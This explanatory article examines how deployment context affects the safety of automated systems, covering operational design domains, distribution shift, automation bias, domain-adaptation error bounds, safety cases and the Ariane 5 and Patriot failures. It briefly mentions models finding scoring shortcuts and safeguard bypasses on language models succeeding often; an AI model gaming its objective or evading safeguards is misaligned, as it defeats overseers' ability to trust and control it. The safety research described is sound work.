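# Why an automated system that is safe in one setting may be unsafe in another, and how to match systems to the settings they were designed for

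## What it means for a system to be safe in a setting

An automated system is a machine or program that does work a person would otherwise do, such as driving a car or checking eye photographs for disease. Its developer designs and tests it for particular conditions, and a good safety record under those conditions may not hold elsewhere. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in either a factory or a care home.

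In the factory, the people at risk are likely to be maintenance staff. They know the machine, and a manager can plan when they come close to it. The most important safeguard may well be a way to turn off the robot's autonomous mode before they start work and turn it on again from a safe distance. In the care home, the robot has to get close to people to do its job, so it would be useless if it shut down whenever somebody came near. The residents are frail and may move unpredictably, and a grip or a fall that would bruise a mechanic can break an old person's hip. For this setting, McDermid and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, point to limits on the force the robot can apply and to the integrity of its control software.

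### Hazard and risk

A system's setting, or deployment context, includes the place where it works, its task, its users, the equipment around it and the consequences of an error. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) adds social and political conditions. For example, a hospital with too few staff may rely too heavily on software to make up for the shortage.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dose rate. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity, so the same hazard can carry very different risks. Suppose the robot grips too hard once in every 100,000 times it touches a person. Factory staff who touch the working robot ten times a year would expect one such grip in 10,000 years. With the same failure rate per touch, a care home where the robot touches residents 200 times a day would expect one about every 16 months,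 and the injury would probably be worse.

A robot can also hurt someone without failing. An arm that swings at the speed its designers chose for moving crates may be far too fast beside a bed. Safety engineers traditionally looked for failures, such as a sticking valve, and assumed that a machine in working order was safe. McDermid and colleagues describe how autonomous vehicles have led engineers to also examine whether a machine's intended function is safe.

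Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Complete freedom from harm is rarely possible, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Habli sees this as a social decision more than a technical one, and argues that the people exposed to the risk, or representatives they trust, should take part in it.

Engineers often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, go further and hold that the safety of any system can be demonstrated only within a defined context. They give the example of a driverless shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks. To judge how dangerous it would be if the shuttle's front lidar (a sensor that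 measures distance with laser light) failed, an analyst must know the route, the junctions and pedestrian crossings on it, the other traffic and the weather.

### Models, systems and who is responsible for them

The model is the trained program, and the system is the model together with its interface, tools, safeguards and people. If the same model chose the robot's movements in the factory and in the care home, but the force limits, off switch and staff training differed, the two buildings would have different systems. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view from a panel of automotive and robotics specialists, who held that a highly capable algorithm does not guarantee a safe product. People disagree about how much anyone can learn about safety from the model alone.

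The developer makes the system, the operator puts it to work in a setting, and the user acts on it or through it. For the robot, these might be a robotics company, the business that runs the care home and a carer on the night shift. In much of the older research on automation, however, the "operator" is the person at the controls. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions for the European Union's AI Act, uses "provider" for the developer and "deployer" for the organisation that uses the system. Its "operator" covers both, as well as importers and distributors.

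### The conditions a system is for

In standards for automated driving, the operational design domain is the set of operating conditions for which the designers specifically built a driving system or one of its features. This is the usual definition, which comes from the engineering body SAE International and is repeated in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). The conditions may include the weather, the time of day, the region and the type of road. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* gives the examples of a slow shuttle, whose domain might be fixed city routes with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system, whose domain might be dry, divided four-lane roads.

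California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023) approved Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT for use on designated highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. The approval excluded city and county streets, construction zones, flooded roads, heavy rain and heavy fog. The driver had to stay behind the wheel, ready to take over when the system signaled.

The California DMV (2026) list of November 5 keeps the daytime restriction and the 40 mph limit for Mercedes-Benz, whose excluded conditions now include heavy smoke, heavy dust and snowstorms. Under the same list, Nuro, another company with a permit for driverless vehicles, may run its vehicles at any hour, in light rain and light to moderate fog, but only in San Mateo and Santa Clara counties and at 25 to 35 mph. Each system is allowed in some conditions where the other is not, so it makes little sense to ask which is safer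 without specifying a road and a time of day.

A domain is of little use if the vehicle can drive itself outside it. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the domain it has named. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle should also detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold, then either hand control to a human driver or bring itself to a state of minimum risk. According to ISO's *Road Vehicles*, an international standard for specifying such domains, the domain is unlimited only at level 5, the highest level of driving automation.

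Engineers do not fully agree on what the term means. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions. Some refer to the conditions a vehicle's designers had in mind, and another to the conditions in which the vehicle can operate safely. The difference matters because a manufacturer can write down a domain before anyone has shown that the vehicle is safe within it.

Medicine has a comparable idea called intended use, which is the purpose and users a maker says its product is for. Regulators judge the product against that statement. The AI Act uses a similar term, "intended purpose", which expressly includes the context and conditions of use, and legal duties depend on it.

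LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, is a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that diabetes causes. Its maker's label, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, restricts it in several ways:

- the users are health care providers;
- the patients are adults of 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy;
- the images must come from one camera, the Topcon NW400;
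- patients who are pregnant, who report symptoms such as blurred vision, or who have had retinal surgery fall outside the label;
- the program does not look for glaucoma or any other disease, and it cannot tell whether someone has diabetes.

The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, had already limited the product to the same camera in its 2018 decision. The evidence came from patients much like those on the label. *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a 2020 article in *American Family Physician*, describes a study of 819 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care practices. The program detected 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease, or 87%, and correctly cleared 90% of those who did not. These figures apply to that group and that camera, and don't directly measure how well the program would work in a clinic for pregnant women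 or a pharmacy with a cheaper camera.

Habli observes that developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid naming a well-defined purpose or context. The operator then has to work out the system's limits, often without access to the model or the data behind it.

### When the data change

The camera restriction guards against distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that learned from simulated high-definition images and will fail if the real camera delivers only 800 by 600 pixels. Some shifts are harder to see, such as when a hospital serves older patients than the hospitals that supplied the training data, or when its staff hold the camera differently.

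The usual check is external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from a place or group not used to build it. A model that does well on patients from the hospital where it was developed may have learned something peculiar to that hospital, and only outside data can reveal this. Even then, the result applies only to the places tested, and another hospital may differ from all of them.

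Distribution shift is only part of what can change between settings. The robot's cameras might capture similar images of hands and arms in both buildings, and the model might interpret them equally well, but the people in one building would still be more easily injured.

### How people rely on automation

Most automated systems share their work with a person, who must decide when to rely on them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A person may trust an autopilot but not have time to switch it on. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A person who trusts a system too much is likely to rely on it when it cannot do the job. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew failed to step in after an automated navigation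 system malfunctioned. A person who trusts a system too little may turn down help that works. Lee and See describe workers in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the possible benefit.

They also use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust follows changes in the system's ability. A driver who feels equally confident in the car on a clear morning and in thickening fog has poor resolution. Poor resolution is a serious weakness when a system moves between settings, because a level of trust that was right in the old setting may be far too high in the new one.

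Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It can lead someone to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to carry out a plainly mistaken instruction. For example, a nurse might ignore a patient's blurred vision because LumineticsCore found no retinopathy, even though the system's label excludes such patients.

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse, the best-known terms for these patterns. Use is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk influence this decision, but people differ so much that it is hard to predict.

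Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" to mean overreliance, in which a person stops monitoring properly or lets the machine's output distort a decision. It need not involve bad intent or breaking a rule. The AI Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" instead covers use outside the intended purpose that a provider could have expected from ordinary human behaviour. A driver who dozes while an automated system drives on an approved highway is misusing it in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. A driver who tries to engage it on a city street comes closer to misuse in the AI Act's sense.

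Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. Designers who want to miss nothing set an alarm to go off at the slightest sign of a problem, often without considering how rare the problem is. If the problem is very rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms, and staff who have answered dozens of them may stop responding. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, notes that earlier research had often found both disuse and misuse.

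Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function without due regard for its effect on the people who work with it, leaving those people to do whatever the machine does not. For example, on January 6, 1996, an automatically controlled subway train near Washington ran past the last station on its line and struck an empty parked train, killing the moving train's driver. The Federal Transit Administration recorded that the train had slid on icy tracks. The NTSB's study of the crash, *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 With Standing Train* (1996), raised as an issue the transit authority's decision to end routine manual driving. Drivers who seldom drive by hand may have little practice to rely on when an automatically controlled train reaches icy track.

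### Three questions

Anyone moving a system to a new setting needs to know whether it will still be safe there. Some changes may make no difference, but others, such as moving from a factory to a care home, can undo the safeguards that its earlier safety record depended on.

The effort needed to make a system safe in more settings also matters. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor for cars, which might drive every wheel or only the rear ones, singly or in pairs. Engineers who analyse the motor without a particular car in mind have to consider all these arrangements, which is more complex than analysing one actual design. Designers have to weigh this extra effort against that of building a separate system for each setting.

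People may not know a system's limits well enough to keep within them. A driver can see that it is night but will find it harder to judge whether the fog already counts as heavy, and a nurse cannot tell from a photograph which kinds of patient the tests left out.

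## Theory: how a change of setting can make a safe system unsafe

A system can become dangerous in a new setting even if its code hasn't changed. This can happen in at least five ways. The inputs may change, the condition the system detects may become more or less common, a cue it uses may no longer predict the outcome, an error may do more harm, or the safeguard or skilled person that caught its errors may be missing. Several of these changes can happen at once. Each of these factors can also change in a way that makes the system safer.

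### The inputs change

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that a company trains on its current users' email, then installs for someone new. People mostly agree on what counts as spam, but everyone receives a different mix of mail. If the new user is a pharmacist, a filter trained on office workers' email may discard many ordinary orders because they are full of drug names.

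McDermid and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car made for French roads would steer unsafely in Germany, or an American one in Britain. They turn this into questions an engineer can check: whether the two countries use different signs, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size. If the signs are smaller in the new country, the car may have to come closer before its cameras can read them, which leaves less time to brake.

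### The condition becomes rarer or commoner

Two numbers usually describe how good a detector is. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Suppose both are 90%. The table shows what happens when three clinics each test 1,000 people.

| Share of people with the condition | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | All-clears that are wrong |
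|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in 5 | 180 | 20 | 80 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |

The share of alarms that are correct is the positive predictive value. In symbols, with the prevalence being the share of people who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

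The detector is equally good at telling ill people from healthy ones in all three clinics. But where the disease is rare, almost everyone tested is healthy, so the tenth of healthy people it wrongly flags outnumber the nine-tenths of ill people it correctly flags. Where one patient in five is ill, a doctor who starts treatment whenever the detector raises an alarm would be right about two times in three. In general screening, where one person in a hundred is ill, the same doctor would treat 11 healthy people for every ill one.

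When the disease becomes more common, the danger is that the detector will clear patients who have it. Where half the patients are ill, one in ten of those it clears has the disease.

The retinopathy program LumineticsCore is a more realistic example. About 24% of the patients in its study had the disease, and roughly three in four of its alarms were correct. At a clinic where only 5% of patients had the disease, about one in three alarms would be correct if the program's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. They may change, though, because where the disease is less common, the patients who have it may be at an earlier stage that is harder to see.

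### A cue no longer goes with the outcome

Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient who has asthma to intensive care, and the extra care works so well that these patients die less often than the others. A model trained on the hospital's records to predict which patients are in danger will associate asthma with lower risk. If another hospital without this practice used the model to decide whom to send home, it would send home some of the patients most at risk.

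The two hospitals might record the same ages, symptoms and diagnoses in the same proportions, so comparing the inputs would not reveal the problem. It would show up only in the outcomes, by which time some patients might have died. The model's developer could correct the error fairly easily after finding it, but might not know which cues the model uses.

### An error costs more

A detector makes two kinds of error, and they rarely do equal harm. The expected harm for each case is:

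prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

In the clinic where one patient in five is ill, suppose the developer offers two versions of the detector. The balanced version correctly classifies 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, while the sensitive version finds 98% of the ill patients but clears only 70% of the healthy ones. We count a false alarm as 1 unit of harm, which might be a week of worry and a second test.

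Suppose first that patients come back every six months. A doctor will probably find a missed case at the next visit, so a miss does only 5 units of harm. The balanced version does 0.2 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.18 units of harm per patient. The sensitive version does 0.2 × 0.02 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.26, so the balanced version is better.

Both versions could also be used in a travelling clinic that sees each patient once, where a miss does 50 units of harm. The patients are just as likely to be ill, and the error rates are the same. The balanced version now does 1.08 units of harm and the sensitive version 0.44, so the sensitive version has become the safer of the two. This reversal happens whenever a miss does more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The balanced version also does six times as much harm as before, and a hospital that had set a limit of, say, 0.5 units would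 have to reject it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply similar reasoning to generative AI. A model cannot determine whether the person in a requested nude image has consented, so it can prevent abuse only by refusing all such requests. Many developers accept this trade-off. A model also cannot determine whether an email is for phishing, but refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. The two cases differ in how harmful it is to wrongly refuse a request or wrongly fulfill one.

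The formula measures both kinds of harm on one scale, so somebody has to decide how many needless operations are as bad as one missed cancer, and a hospital and its patients may disagree about that. The formula also gives an average, which can look acceptable while one group of patients bears most of the harm.

### A safeguard is missing

Suppose the detector misses 10% of ill patients, but an experienced nurse rechecks every image it clears and catches four in five of its misses. Only 2% of ill patients then go home undiagnosed. If a clinic without such a nurse buys the detector, 10% will go home undiagnosed. A test of the detector alone would give the same result in both places.

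In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe that partly automated work has usually depended on human oversight as a central safeguard. They add that this oversight can fail even when the person is there, for example where staff don't feel safe disagreeing with the AI. A clinic that employs the nurse might therefore still lose the protection.

Engineers try to design systems so that no single failure can cause a hazard. A clinic that removed the nurse would lose that protection, and might try to restore it by adding a second detector. If that detector also missed 10% of ill patients, but its misses were unrelated to the first one's, only 1% would get past both. However, McDermid and colleagues warn that two "different" models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. If both missed exactly the same patients, 10% would still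 get past them.

### What learning theory can say about error in a new domain

A set of images does not show how serious an error would be or whether a nurse is present. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from data, covers the other changes in setting and is used to work out how wrong a model could be on data from somewhere new.

If a developer tests a finished model on 10,000 cases chosen at random from one setting, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate in that setting within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that this guarantee does not carry over to a different setting.

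Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit for that situation. They use "domain" to mean a particular mix of inputs together with the rule that gives the correct answers, so it is a narrower idea than an operational design domain. Their limit applies to any model h from a given family of models:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½D + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) ÷ m′] + λ

- εₜ(h) is the error rate in the new, or target, domain, which is what the operator wants to know.
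- εₛ(h) is the error rate in the old, or source, domain.
- D is an estimate of the divergence between the two sets of inputs. It takes pairs of models from the family and looks for the pair whose rate of disagreement differs most between the domains, then doubles that difference. If two models agree on nearly all the old images but often disagree on the new ones, the old data cannot show which to trust.
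- The square root allows for having only a sample of m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain. It grows with d, a measure of how flexible the family is, and with the confidence required, which is 1 − δ.
- λ is the combined error, over both domains, of the one model in the family that does best across the two.

The proof compares h with that best model, h*. In the new domain, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate in the old domain plus half the divergence. In the old domain, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the limit, where λ is the sum of h*'s error rates in the two domains.

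If the old error rate were 5%, half the divergence were 20 percentage points and λ were 4%, the new error rate could be at most 29%, ignoring sampling error. This is only an upper bound, so the new rate might still be 5%.

In practice, an operator can rarely calculate a useful ceiling. λ depends on the correct answers in the new domain, which the operator doesn't have. The operator has to assume that λ is small, and the asthma example shows how that assumption can fail, because no single rule is right about the same patients in both hospitals. The sampling term is also often very large. With a flexibility d of 1,000 and a million unlabelled inputs from each domain, it comes to about 68 percentage points at 95% confidence. Large neural networks are far more flexible than that, which can push the ceiling above 100%, where it no longer rules out any error rate.

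Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 published limits of this general kind and found that none of the original papers had computed its whole limit. For neural networks, the divergence is often impractical to calculate. They then calculated four limits for handwritten digits and for chest X-rays from two large collections, and all four exceeded 100%. Some became reasonably tight after they used part of the training data to narrow down the networks under consideration.

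That success required two favourable conditions, which the researchers had built into the tasks. A given image had the same chance of each label in both domains, and every kind of image in the new domain also appeared in the old one. The first condition rules out a change like the one in the asthma example, and outside an experiment nobody can verify it from unlabelled data.

Older limits on a newly trained model's error included the lowest error that any model in the family could achieve on the old data. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that a different training objective removes this term. λ remains because it is unavoidable in the worst case, and it generally cannot be estimated without labels from the new domain. Stavropoulos also works with algorithms that may refuse to produce a model when they cannot certify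 that it will carry over, but their guarantee is still relative to λ.

Other researchers use a practical estimate. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD* (short here for "overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy"), build on a method that trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the original on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The more the two disagree on new data, the higher the original's error might be. Mishra and Liu's version gave tighter estimates on several real datasets while remaining reliable. But it assumes that the correct answers follow the same rule in old and new data, and that the critic's answers differ from the original's at least as much as the correct answers do. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), the accuracy of such a limit on error depends critically on how well the critic's disagreement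 is estimated.

An operator who can get labels can use a much simpler method, having experts work out the correct answers for 1,000 randomly chosen cases from the new setting and measuring the model's error rate on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the model's true error rate in that setting is within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured rate, with 95% confidence, and λ no longer matters. Labeling can be expensive where a correct answer requires a biopsy or a year of follow-up, and for rare conditions 1,000 cases may include only ten ill patients.

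### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, a model is not safe or unsafe in itself. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may only tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to click a link. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. They therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

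The essay is mainly about misuse, including harmless-looking misuse such as cheating on homework. It says that its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and several other problems. It also accepts that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so developers should train models to refuse to make it.

The phishing argument is strong within its scope, because training can't give a model information that it doesn't receive. The argument is weaker for a model that receives more information. If the same model writes the email, builds the fake bank page and collects the passwords, it receives most of the evidence.

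Another difficulty is that a model keeps its abilities wherever it is used. If it cannot write working attack software, it cannot do that harm in any setting. McDermid and colleagues describe a proposed safety argument of this type, called "inability", in which a model is considered safe because it could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. They doubt how strong such an argument can be when nobody fully understands the model. If testers fail to make it do something, they may just not have tried hard enough. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to find out what attackers could do with the newest models, and the answer depends partly on the models.

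In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. His claim is about where to intervene, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's title is about what safety is. Narayanan and Kapoor also say explicitly that testing and aligning models is not useless, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

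A manufacturer can measure a rope's breaking strength without knowing who will buy it, but whether the rope is safe depends on what the buyer hangs from it and who is standing underneath. Similarly, a developer can measure a model's error rate on a defined set of cases, or its ability to do a defined task, but needs to know the setting to say how much harm the model will cause.

Habli and colleagues go as far as saying that a general-purpose model "does not, on its own, have the capability of producing harm". Even a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would cause harm that way only if a novice had bad intentions and the necessary materials. This is true, but a developer who releases a model to everyone cannot choose its settings, and some users will have bad intentions. Tests of what such a model can do are therefore also tests of what it could be used for in the worst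 setting.

### A risk assessment for each use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that general models have so many possible applications that nobody can assess their safety in general. The paper, written for the security company Trail of Bits and posted on arXiv in 2026, proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving and assessing risk separately for each intended use. Aviation already works somewhat like this, since regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no certificate for vehicles in general.

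Her domain for an AI system has five parts: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise (such as training data or the user interface), the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors choose an application, then go through the other parts, listing hazards. They rate each hazard for severity and likelihood, decide on measures to reduce it, and rate it again, repeating these steps until no unacceptable risk remains.

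One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that classifies skin cancers. The hazard is that the training data represent some groups of people poorly, and the trigger is using the program on a patient who is not white. The program may then classify a cancer as benign. Khlaaf's template lists the hazard as "critical" in severity and "probable" in likelihood.

The proposal covers costs and safeguards, which tests of a model leave out, but it gives no method for determining likelihood. Khlaaf says this is beyond the scope of the paper, and that finding the probability of failure in AI systems is an open problem. Without that probability, an assessor can list the hazards of a new setting but can only guess at the risk.

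This approach also suits some products better than others. A bank that wants a model to help review loan applications has a definite use, definite users and people who could assess the model. A public chatbot has no definite list of uses. A car may detect heavy rain and stop, but a chatbot may not be able to tell whether a question about drug doses comes from a nurse, a novelist or somebody planning to harm themselves. Khlaaf replies, in effect, that developers should not have to address every conceivable use before anyone assesses a particular one.

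Much of this work would fall to operators. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, argues that operators need their own safety experts because each handoff from maker to operator puts the system in a context the previous party could not see. The essay acknowledges that some work, such as studying a model's internals, is easier for the companies that build the model.

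### Joining the two kinds of assessment

McDermid and colleagues call the study of a general model's abilities and tendencies "upstream" safety, and the study of a system in its setting "downstream" safety. They want to connect the two. Upstream tests would identify general ways a model goes wrong, such as finding a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task. Downstream engineers would then work out what effects each could have in a particular setting.

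Chemical engineers already use a similar method, the hazard and operability study. They go through a plant with a list of prompts, asking what would happen if something did not arrive, arrived when it shouldn't, arrived in too great a quantity, or was the wrong substance. For a model that plans ships' voyages, an engineer might ask what would happen if it left out a warning about shallow water, and whether an officer on the bridge would notice.

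Some traditional safety work aims for at most one unsafe failure per million hours, whereas attempts to get round a language model's safeguards may succeed tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether even this rate is acceptable depends on the use. If the model only suggests recipes, a broken safeguard may do little damage.

Their proposal is still a research programme. They call part of it speculative and give no complete worked example. Safety engineers also do most of this analysis by hand, which McDermid and colleagues consider unmanageable because general models have so many uses and change so fast.

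### Safety cases

Such work is usually compiled into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to Habli and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry first adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and railway industries adopted them later, after their own disasters.

Under this structure, evidence from one setting may not be enough to support a safety claim about another. If a pharmacy wanted to use LumineticsCore with a cheaper camera, the original study would still be sound, but somebody would have to add new evidence to the safety case, or an argument that the camera makes no difference.

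Habli and colleagues think a safety case for AI should combine separate arguments about the ethical trade-offs, the whole system, and the model, whether it serves one purpose or many. They give the example of a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors know that a drug that raises blood pressure is dangerous for a patient whose pressure is already high. During training, developers can therefore penalise the model for recommending the drug for such a patient, and the safety case can trace that penalty back to the danger.

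Companies that build the most advanced models have also begun to adopt safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that much of this work uses the name without enough of the method. Traditional safety cases begin early in development and continue until the system goes out of service. They argue that the newer ones focus on whether to release a finished model, and are often little more than a report that testers found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development and not merely because planes didn't crash in tests.

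This criticism matters when a system moves to a new setting because, unlike a list of passed tests, a record of why developers made each choice helps an operator see which choices depended on the old conditions. Yet Feakins and colleagues' own example starts from the goal that an advanced AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", which specifies no application. That may be reasonable for the gravest dangers, which a developer would want to prevent everywhere, but such a goal would be little help to a hospital that wants to know whether the same model can safely summarise patients' notes.

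Expected harm is also hard to calculate for such dangers. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite, and so would the risk. Under British safety regulation, those responsible must instead make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until someone judges that further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

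There is little firm evidence that safety cases make anything safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because studies have shown they work. They also warn that a safety case can become a paper exercise, a danger that a review highlighted after Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

### What theory leaves open

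Theory can show that moving a system could make it more dangerous, but not by how much. A hospital with sicker patients may also have more experienced staff, and researchers must measure both effects to know which is larger. The prevalence calculation is exact only if the error rates stay the same in the new setting, and the limit that Ben-David and colleagues proved may be far above the true error. To find the size of the effect, researchers have to study systems that have been moved, for example by testing one clinical tool at several hospitals or checking whether a language model's safety training carries over to new tasks.

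## Accident investigations: systems used outside their design conditions

When a system causes a disaster in a new setting, investigators may be able to trace how the change of setting led to the accident by recovering the system's computers, reading its code and interviewing the people who used it. The cases below concern a rocket, a missile-defence battery and a car, each used under conditions its designers had not planned for or had advised against.

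### Ariane 5: guidance software from an older rocket

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. Its guidance unit, especially the software, was almost the same as the one on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The unit measures the rocket's angle and movement and sends the measurements to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to one number in this unit.

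The number, called horizontal bias, came from a routine that aligned the unit before launch, and it grew with the rocket's horizontal speed. The software calculated it in a format that can hold very large values, then converted it to a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. A larger value would cause an error, and the specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any error.

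The engineers knew that such conversions could fail. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three, including horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias did stay within its limit.

The alignment routine also had no use after liftoff. Ariane 4's engineers let it run for about 40 seconds of flight so that if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could restart the countdown without spending 45 minutes on a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change something that had worked well.

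But Ariane 5 followed a different path, and its horizontal speed built up five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, the horizontal bias passed its limit in the back-up guidance unit, which shut down. The active unit ran the same software and shut down about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a turn that had not happened. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees to its direction of travel and began to break apart, and its self-destruct system fired, as designed.

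A backup computer protects a rocket against a random hardware fault, but not against a mistake in software that both computers share. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the programme had concentrated on random faults, which is why a faulty computer was meant to shut down and let the backup take over. The board said this shutdown "finally proved fatal", since the computer could have kept sending its best estimate of the rocket's angle.

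The board also asked why nobody had caught the problem. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. The supplier could have run that test on the ground by feeding in simulated acceleration signals while a turntable moved the unit, and the board concluded that this would have exposed the failure. Engineers had planned to include real guidance units in their simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software substitutes, partly because they considered the units already proven.

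The board accepted the technical reasons for that decision but saw "a definite risk" in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. It recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and searching all the flight software for unstated assumptions. It also thought that every device on which a mission depends should be required to have a statement of its operating limits. This would have let engineers compare the guidance unit's limits with the new rocket's trajectory.

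### Patriot in 1991: a battery that ran for too long

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find airborne targets and fires missiles to destroy them. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, the system's designers expected it to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. They also expected each battery to stay in one place for only a few hours, to avoid detection.

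In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army placed Patriots at fixed sites in Saudi Arabia and Israel to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about 3,750 mph. Some batteries now ran for days without a break.

After the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses its speed and the time of the detection to predict where it will be next. The radar then processes only what it detects in that area, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud. An error in the time therefore makes the system look in the wrong place. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out how the error arose:

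1. The clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. After 100 hours it had reached 3,600,000.
2. The computer multiplied this count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, so the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. The stored value was too small by about one part in 1,048,576.
3. One hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, and 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 is 0.3433. The calculated time was therefore about a third of a second behind.

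GAO calculated how far the range gate would move as a result:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

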